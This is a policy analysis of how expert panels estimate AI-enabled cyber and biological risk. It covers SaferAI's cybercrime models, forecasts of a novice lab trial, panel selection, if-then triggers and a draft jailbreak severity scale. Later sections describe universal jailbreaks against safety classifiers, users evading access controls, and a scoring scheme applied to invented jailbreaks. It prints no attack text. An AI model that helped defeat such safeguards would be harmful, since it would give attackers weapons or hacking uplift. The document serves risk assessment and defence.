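Whether the simple average or the geometric mean is better depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the three has understood the danger correctly and nobody knows which, the simple average makes sense, because a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 10% adds 3.3 percentage points to the combined estimate. If all three have seen the same evidence and are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the geometric mean is more natural. Organisers rarely know which case applies, so they should at least choose the rule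 before they see the estimates, and publish the individual estimates so that others can try a different rule.

### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

SaferAI has used IDEA to estimate how AI affects cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine scenarios, from simple phishing to state espionage. Each has four components: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The team first estimated the risk without AI from crime statistics and past cases, and had a specialist review each scenario. To check one reviewer, they secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three.

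They then asked how the components would change as AI improved, using tasks from two existing tests of AI models' hacking skills. In effect, they asked experts to suppose that a particular task was the hardest a model could do reliably (more than nine times in ten), and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to succeed at a given step. When a new model appears, the organisers can reuse the answers by looking up its test results.

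SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which had ten components to estimate at up to five levels of AI ability. Each expert could have to give 50 sets of estimates, with reasons for each, followed by a second round after an online discussion run by superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). To save time, the team skipped steps at which attackers already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

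The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more about quantities when the imagined AI model was more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Some experts also made plain mistakes. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI estimate they had just seen, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

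SaferAI gave each expert equal weight and combined their answers in a simulation that repeated the calculation many times. Each run used only one expert's answers, because averaging the answers to each question separately can give a result that no expert believes. For example, if one expert expects 1,000 attempts with a 1% chance of success each, and another expects 100 attempts with a 10% chance, both expect ten successful attacks. Averaging the attempts and the chances separately would give 550 attempts with a 5.5% chance, or about 30 successful attacks.

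Equal weighting visibly affected the result. The average simulated loss was higher than the loss in at least three-quarters of the individual runs, so a minority of very large estimates accounted for much of it.

Consulting human experts on all nine scenarios would have been too slow and expensive, so SaferAI also had an AI model play five security specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one. The simulated experts also disagreed less, perhaps because a single model playing all five lacks the varied experience of five people. The other eight scenarios rely on simulated estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible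 values.

The AI models of autumn 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right for a human panel of nine. Their more lasting contribution is showing experts exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may otherwise never discover that one expects twice as many attackers and the other fifty times as many.

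### Turning estimates into expected harm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues build on SaferAI's method to put the companies' differing thresholds on one scale, expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and by the harm from each success. They do this with and without the AI model, then add up the differences across all types of attack to get the extra harm from the model.

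Here is an example with invented numbers for one type of attack:

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 10% | $2 million | $200 million |
| With the model, on public release | 1,500 | 12% | $2 million | $360 million |

The model adds $160 million of expected harm a year. If it only increased the number of attempts, it would add $100 million, so the higher chance of success accounts for the remaining $60 million.

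The last step multiplies the extra harm by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. Public access through the company's own service has a factor of 1, which leaves the extra harm at $160 million in this invented example. If a safety classifier halved attackers' effective access, the extra harm would fall to $80 million. If trusted access cut that access to 1%, the extra harm would be $1.6 million. Letting anyone download the model might double the extra harm to $320 million, because users could remove the safeguards. A company can therefore have good reason to give a model to vetted defenders but not the public, and it can use this calculation to work out how effective the vetting must be.

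Anterola and colleagues ran the full calculation for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Public release added about $68 billion a year, release with safety filters $39 billion and trusted access $0.3 billion. They compared these figures with $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that counts as catastrophic under California's law. (The comparison is loose, since most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes.)

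Apart from the $500 billion, most of the inputs are the team's own guesses, as they make clear. Their figures for how much each kind of release reduces attackers' access are not based on measurements. They estimated one important chance of success in two ways and got 60% and 8.4%. They also left out the benefits of AI to defenders, which are probably greatest against the simple, high-volume crimes that make up most of the total.

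The conclusion about public release would hold even if the estimate of extra harm were much too high, because that harm would have to be 68 times smaller to fall below $1 billion. The conclusion about trusted access is more sensitive to error because it depends on vetting that reduces attackers' access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them, and nobody has published evidence that any programme achieves this. That 1.5% target may be the model's most useful output for a company, and an auditor could test it.

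### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same calculation for biological weapons but stopped before producing a number. So few attacks are on record that a panel would have to estimate all three figures (attempts, chance of success and casualties) from judgement alone, and no one could check the estimates against events.

A biological attack also has several stages, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. If there were six stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the overall chance would be about 1.6%. An AI model that made two of the stages certain would raise it to 6.3%. But if one of the remaining stages had only a 1% chance, the overall chance could not exceed 1%, however much the model helped with the others. The overall chance therefore depends on the hardest practical stages, which existing tests of AI models mostly miss.

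Experts also disagree about how to connect the stages. If an attacker has several ways past an obstacle, the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance that any particular one does, so a calculation that assumes a single route will make the attack look more difficult than it is.

The best available trials don't fill the gap in the evidence. In tests that Anthropic ran of nearly the whole process, people scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The second figure was just short of the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. But the trials were small, Anthropic reported no margins of error, and nobody else can repeat them. RAND's 2024 trial, which had a proper comparison group, found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without the AI models of the time. However, it graded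 whole plans and didn't estimate the chance of success at each stage.

Experts who advised the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed to three difficulties: biological data are uncertain, results vary from place to place, and much laboratory skill is never written down. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* recommended choosing measurable warning signs and agreeing what to do when they appear, even where nobody can calculate the full risk.

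Anterola and colleagues were right not to propose a figure that regulators might enforce. But a company that sets a biological threshold is still acting on some belief about the danger, and nobody can examine that belief without a number. A wide range with reasons would be more honest than a precise figure and more useful than no estimate. To produce such a range, Anterola and colleagues want a panel that includes biosecurity specialists, weapons experts and biodefence practitioners. A European group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, is working on the problem, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling.

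### Workshops and exercises

A government that wants to know which mitigations are possible and what could go wrong with them may learn more by having people from different fields work together than by asking for numerical estimates. In January 2026, RAND and Helena brought 22 people to Washington for two days, including AI researchers, biotechnology and industry leaders, biosecurity experts, ethicists and "systems thinkers". The organisers divided them into small teams, and each team worked on part of the route from an AI model to a biological attack, such as the model's abilities, weak points in supply chains or gaps in governance.

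The teams produced a set of technical, legal and organisational mitigations, with early implementation plans and a list of who would be responsible for what. They also recorded what each measure depended on, how it could fail and what drawbacks it would have. A Delphi questionnaire is poorly suited to such work, because its organisers have to know the options before they can ask about them. But a team that has spent two days on a plan may become attached to it, so it would make sense to give the finished plans to a separate panel, whose members could privately estimate how much each would reduce the risk.

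RAND ran ten exercises, with a total of 119 participants, to test decisions under pressure. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion. The group worked out what the crisis meant, considered options its staff had prepared and recommended a course of action.

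Repeating an exercise with different people shows which conclusions depend on who takes part. Shenk and colleagues report that participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need. Their other advice depended on a few underlying judgements. Some thought AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse, while others thought it changes them completely. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular attackers, what should justify escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

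That list is probably more useful to a real official than the recommendations. A president who hears "restrict the models" can't evaluate the advice without knowing that it is based on the assumption that AI has changed the threat completely. But the scenario probably shaped the outcome, since people who have just spent hours responding to a simulated pandemic are likely to ask for better early warning of pandemics.

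### Who chooses the panel

The people who choose the experts can change the result as much as the people who choose the combining rule, even if no expert lies or changes their mind. If the organisers of the three-person panel above had invited two more people who also said 10%, the simple average would have risen from 3.7% to 6.2% and the geometric mean from 1.0% to 2.6%.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of opinion on mitigations, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The organisers chose the experts for their publications, positions and participation in major conferences, and only 7.9% worked in industry. At least 91% of the experts considered every measure technically feasible. People who would have to build the measures might have been less confident. The survey also assumed that companies would carry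 out the measures well under competent regulators.

Experts also partly select themselves. Of the 826 invitations Saeri and colleagues could trace, 20% led to a completed survey. SaferAI's nine experts were about a fifth of those it approached. In both cases the people who declined may have been busier, less worried about AI or more sceptical that anyone can put numbers on such risks. Organisers can partly address this by asking those who decline one or two short questions, and by paying for people's time. Payment matters most for clinicians and volunteer software maintainers, whose employers usually won't release them for a month of part-time work on an AI study.

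For a decision about a particular model, the developer should not choose the panel alone. Professional societies in virology, medicine and computer security could instead nominate candidates against published criteria, and the organisers could draw names at random within each field. The draw makes it harder to pack the panel, but it can miss the few people who know most about an unusual danger, so the organisers might reserve some places for them and explain each choice.

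Every panellist should declare employers, funding, shares and any products or research that the decision would affect. In the 272-person study, the core team declared no competing interests but noted that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the team said the bank had no influence on the data or their interpretation.

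Saeri and colleagues report only combined results, and argue that this anonymity limits the effect of such interests. It protects panellists from pressure by their employers, but biased estimates can still enter the average, and it makes the bias harder to see. Organisers can keep names secret and still publish the results by group. Readers should be able to see whether security experts who sell products based on an AI model consistently think it safer than those who don't.

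### When to record disagreement instead of resolving it

Sometimes a group needs a single answer. For example, companies can't share warnings about attackers if each defines a serious incident differently, and agreeing on a definition matters more than which one they choose. Further rounds also help when experts disagree because they misread the question or didn't know about a piece of evidence.

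Experts can converge because they are tired, or because they assume the majority must know something. Suppose half of a panel thinks a model adds almost nothing to the risk of an epidemic, and the other half thinks it adds a great deal. Calling the risk "moderate" would describe a view that nobody holds. If the panel instead records that the two halves disagree about whether beginners could learn a particular laboratory skill from the model, a developer can pay for a trial to find out.

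Saeri and colleagues distinguish their panel's disagreements about facts from those about values. Better evidence could largely settle who is exposed to a risk, but not who should be responsible for it. When a panel disagrees about values, another round of estimates is a waste of time. The panel should instead describe the choice and leave it to someone with the authority to make it.

Companies could already publish such disagreements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. Its criteria include whether a report describes notable disagreements about what the results mean, what evidence would have changed the conclusions, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. If a company listed its own virologists' objections, outsiders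 would know where to start checking.

Recording experts' disagreement has a serious drawback, because a company that receives estimates from 0.1% to 10% can act on whichever it likes best. The organisers can prevent this by agreeing with the company beforehand how it will use the range. The company might agree to add safeguards whenever at least a quarter of the panel puts the risk above a stated level, even if the average is below it. Dissenting experts can then affect the decision without persuading the rest.

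## How accurate expert judgements have been

The experts who estimate epidemic risk also predict results that can be measured within a year or two, such as a model's score on a virology test or the share of beginners who finish a laboratory task. Nobody can check their risk estimates against events, so these shorter-term predictions are the best available guide to how much weight to give a panel, and several important ones have been wrong.

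### The 2025 forecast of epidemic risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published what it called the largest study so far of expert views on AI and bioweapons. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. The panel had 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biology. Of these experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

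The institute asked experts for the chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. It rose to 1.5%, or one every 67 years, if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (the 322 troubleshooting questions described earlier).

Most of the panel thought no model would do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another of the study's milestones, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

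Taken literally, the panel's answers then implied that the risk had already risen fivefold. Experts don't seem to have believed this. Some months after o3's result, the institute put a similar question to 77 other experts and superforecasters, and their median was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two panels contained different people. But the first panel believed the milestone was years away, so it had probably imagined a model much more useful to an attacker than o3 turned out to be.

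The first panel also estimated the effect of mitigations. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept frontier models off public download and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The mitigations would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the increase, provided they worked.

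These forecasts are precise enough to dispute, but some expert judgements are too vague to score. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports one such judgement from a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

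Active Site's laboratory trial was a much clearer test of forecasters. The 153 beginners worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The AI group could use the best models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants succeeded if they finished three core tasks, which together stood in for producing a virus.

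In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the 77 people mentioned above (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the trial's results before anyone outside the trial knew them.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
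| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew most about the work but made the worst predictions, which is evidence that training beginners doesn't enable them to judge what beginners will manage. One possible reason is that a student in a virology laboratory has a supervisor who notices mistakes, whereas the trial's participants had only safety training and a short course on using AI, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed. The trial's designers made a similar mistake when they planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% after consulting experts and running pilots.

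The virologists did better on how much AI would help. Their medians imply that it would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double it. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. (Dividing one median by another is crude, and with only 17 virologists none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.)

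After the forecasters learned the trial's results, 65 of them answered the question about epidemics again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together. At first, a quarter had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. But they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

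### Why planning tests and laboratory trials disagree

AI helps people much more in studies done on paper or on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the scores from these trials alongside those of other studies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols.

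| Study | Models | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, laboratory pilot | A 2024 version of Claude | Basic laboratory work, 8 people | No sign of uplift |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Eight weeks of laboratory work, 153 people | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Anthropic, planning trials | Claude 4 models, mid-2025 | Written plans | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
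| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly mid-2025 | Biology problems on a screen, 57 people | 4.16 times as accurate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Released by October 2025 | Written laboratory protocols | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times as high |

Zhang and colleagues and the Active Site trial used many of the same models, so the choice of models doesn't explain the gap. Their tasks differed more. Someone answering a question on a screen can copy the model's answer and get credit immediately. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, so some novices would have done better by relying more on the model's answers. In a laboratory, a beginner has to carry out the model's advice by hand, and a wrong answer can set the work back by days.

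Beginners also struggle to recognise wrong advice and may not know what to ask, whereas an expert may see the error and ask a better question. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

Researchers disagree about whether using AI more helps. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The UK institute found in its internal laboratory studies that people who used a model more were more likely to succeed. But keener participants might both use the model more and work harder, so this doesn't show that the model helped.

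Much of the apparent conflict comes from how few people succeeded in Active Site's trial. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and its members who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. The trial's finding of no significant uplift is therefore much weaker than a finding of no uplift. The trial does make a fourfold effect on ordinary laboratory tasks unlikely, at least for novices using those models.

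Small planning trials can also be wrongly reassuring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. But comparing two models can't show how much either adds to an internet search, and Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and included a large outlier. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

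### What newer models change

The Active Site trial tested models that are now more than a year old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for SecureBio and RAND. They focused on a task that began with a purely computational step, choosing the right materials and method.

Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a workable combination of materials and a workable method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

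This weakens the argument that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. Models had often given bad advice on the step they should have been best at, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also give better answers to badly written questions. The 41% is an upper estimate, though, because the people who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work.

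Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so a beginner's inexperience is a weak defence. Active Site's results give them some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected to depend on a mentor. But the same beginners mostly failed at the other core tasks. Repeating the trial with current models would be more persuasive than either side's interpretation of the existing results.

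After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They were assuming that models would improve slowly, but models' test scores have repeatedly risen faster than forecasters expected. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

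Trials of novices may also miss the people who would gain most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts are harder to test, one of the Active Site trial's authors explains in a post for METR (2026), because they are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for novel research. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether developers are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly.

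### How the claims about Mythos held up

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security specialists were less alarmed by May. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still needed skilled people to direct the models and check their findings.

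In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguished finding a flaw from writing code that exploits it. Combining about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, it estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, but several of the tests they relied on had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others were too easy to show differences between strong models.

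Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is harder to assess. Among 21 major organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage probably lies more in judging which flaws are real and serious, which still saves defenders a lot of work.

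The UK institute tested the model directly and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. On the 32-step network attack, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

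Anthropic was right that AI's ability to exploit vulnerabilities had jumped sharply, and the practitioners were right that a test result doesn't show that a real attack would succeed. Both judgements go out of date quickly. In the institute's April test, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* later reported that a newer version had completed every simulation the institute had.

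### Three kinds of error, and who could have prevented them

The most consistent mistake has been to underestimate the pace of AI. Biologists and biosecurity experts did so in the 2025 study. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked predictions from its 2022 tournament and found that participants had also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, the group that came closest to predicting Active Site's results, had underestimated it the most.

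Even people who test models for a living have underestimated how fast they are improving. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK institute says that in November 2025 it thought the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

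Adding clinicians or hospital security staff to a panel would hardly have corrected this, since they are no better placed than virologists to judge AI progress. Adding people who build or test models would probably have helped a little. Showing every panellist the latest models' scores and asking them again after each major release would help more.

A wider mix of forecasters did reduce a different error, misjudging real-world difficulty. Virologists alone predicted that 30% of unaided beginners would succeed, while the full group of 77 predicted 12%, much closer to the actual 6.6%. But most of the improvement came from superforecasters, who are skilled in forecasting rather than in another relevant profession. People who regularly watch untrained beginners work without close supervision, such as managers of community laboratories, might have done better still, though nobody has tested this.

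The case for consulting more professions is stronger in cybersecurity. A developer can count the flaws its model finds, but a network defender knows that an intruder must also avoid detection, and a software maintainer can tell whether the flaws matter. Defenders and maintainers raised these points within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. If Anthropic had consulted more of them beforehand, it could have explained more clearly which abilities were new.

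These two errors can partly cancel out, because underestimating the pace of AI makes a panel too relaxed, while overestimating what beginners can do with its help makes the panel too worried. A panel that made both mistakes could still arrive at a sensible figure for the overall risk, but only by luck, and correcting just one of them would make the figure wrong.

Experts can also misjudge how well safeguards work. The 2025 panel's low estimate of 0.4% depended on developers keeping frontier models off public download and protecting them against jailbreaks. But anyone can already download models that RAND's testers found comparable to frontier ones. Uren (2026) similarly argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting one company's model protects people from hacking only until a downloadable model catches up.

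Protection against jailbreaks is improving but incomplete. By December 2025 the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In biology, one of the best-defended areas, its experts took ten minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models for work that could support biological weapons. It concluded that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls.

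A panel made up mostly of biologists and biosecurity researchers is poorly placed to foresee such failures. Professional jailbreakers know how classifiers fail, DNA suppliers know how often their staff approve odd orders without proper checks, and intelligence officials know who uses false identities. A wider mix of professions would plausibly help more with safeguards than with either of the other two errors. The evidence for this is indirect because the 2025 panel estimated the effect of safeguards in an imagined future, so its estimates can't be checked against real outcomes. Organisers could instead ask a mixed panel how many hours of expert testing a new model will withstand before someone finds a universal jailbreak, then compare each profession's answers with the result.

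## Agreeing in advance on triggers and severity scales

Experts who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if a particular sign of it appears. A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that sets off a specified action. Experts can agree on triggers without an accurate forecast, which is useful because forecasts about AI have often been wrong.

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky described "if-then commitments", which tie a dangerous capability to the mitigations it requires. He had helped to develop the idea in 2023, and companies' safety frameworks take the same approach. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer could release it only in a form that reliably kept even determined users from getting that help, and would have to store it where terrorists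 were very unlikely to steal it.

Karnofsky saw this as a compromise, because people who expect such a model soon would also expect safeguards soon, while people who never expect one would expect little to be required beyond testing. According to METR, companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published one by December 2025.

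Each company wrote its own rules, and some didn't specify which mitigations each dangerous capability would require. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, for example, listed dangerous capabilities and possible mitigations but left the company to match them case by case. Anthropic later weakened its commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside experts grade developers, urged Anthropic to reverse that change and to adopt numerical thresholds tied to risk. One reason to agree on triggers with other people is that a company can revise its own commitments without anyone else's consent.

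### The bird-flu alert and three triggers for AI

In 2023 the White House Situation Room told Panjabi, then the government's top biosecurity official, that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. If the virus had started to spread between people, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately.

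Panjabi advised waiting. His team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency. They worked with health officials to compare data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and did not disturb the president.

Panjabi credits the trigger with preventing both neglect and overreaction. His story is better evidence about overreaction. The trigger was never met, so nobody learned whether officials would have spent the money if it had been. Sustained transmission is also a late signal, because the virus is already spreading by then. But the team could check for it quickly because hospitals had records from normal years.

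In October 2026 Panjabi proposed three triggers for AI and biology, each with a paired action:

| Evidence to watch for | Paired action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators try to misuse models before release, so that nobody has to rely on voluntary disclosure |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace designs |
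| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous biological work | Wider screening at DNA suppliers, at laboratories that run experiments remotely and for desktop DNA synthesisers |

A model that only answers a dangerous question would not set off any of these triggers, because Panjabi is looking for signs that AI is helping people turn knowledge into physical work. He agrees with Bill Gates that AI crossed a threshold in weapon design this year, but says no action followed because nobody had decided what to do when that happened.

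The first two actions are mostly ways of noticing the trigger. Independent testing could reveal what novices can now do, and a supplier could learn from a watermark that AI had designed a sequence. Both would have to be in place before the trigger occurs, so a government that adopted the list would also have to decide how to respond when a supplier reports an order for such a sequence. It could call the police, warn other suppliers or make a developer restrict its model.

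The wording also needs to be more precise. AI has helped novices a lot with biology problems on a screen but not significantly in Active Site's laboratory trial, so one expert could reasonably say that the first trigger has already fired and another that it hasn't. A usable version would name the tasks, the comparison group and the margin. It could, for example, require novices with AI to succeed twice as often as novices with only the internet. Active Site's trial was too small to detect such a difference reliably, so the rule would also have to require a larger trial.

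### How the jailbreak severity scale works

When Amazon's jailbreak led to the export controls of June 2026, companies and officials had no shared way of saying how serious it was. On 30 June Anthropic outlined a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic published a fuller draft in July. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

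- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer cannot quickly block the jailbreak. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

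In November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, released a successor, version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, with nearly the same four criteria, each scored from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

Two invented cases show how the scoring works. In the first, a researcher with special access and a lot of computing power finds a short message that unlocks nearly everything a new model could do without safeguards. This includes writing malware and finding flaws that no other tool can find. Any novice could use the message, but only the researcher and the developer know it. In the second, a popular post explains how to make the model point out one old flaw that free scanners already detect.

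| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful message, still secret | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The same message after a leak | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Popular trick that reveals an old flaw | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The popular trick scores six points, but they don't matter because it gives an attacker nothing new. The secret message scores nine, which is already serious, and a leak would raise its score to the maximum even if the model didn't change.

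Scores can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could do everything that Amazon's technique had made Fable 5 do, so the jailbreak would probably have scored at or near zero. An agreed scale would have given officials a reason to ask for those tests before sending their letter. But it might not have changed their decision, because the scale rates one known technique at a time and officials were also worried about future ones.

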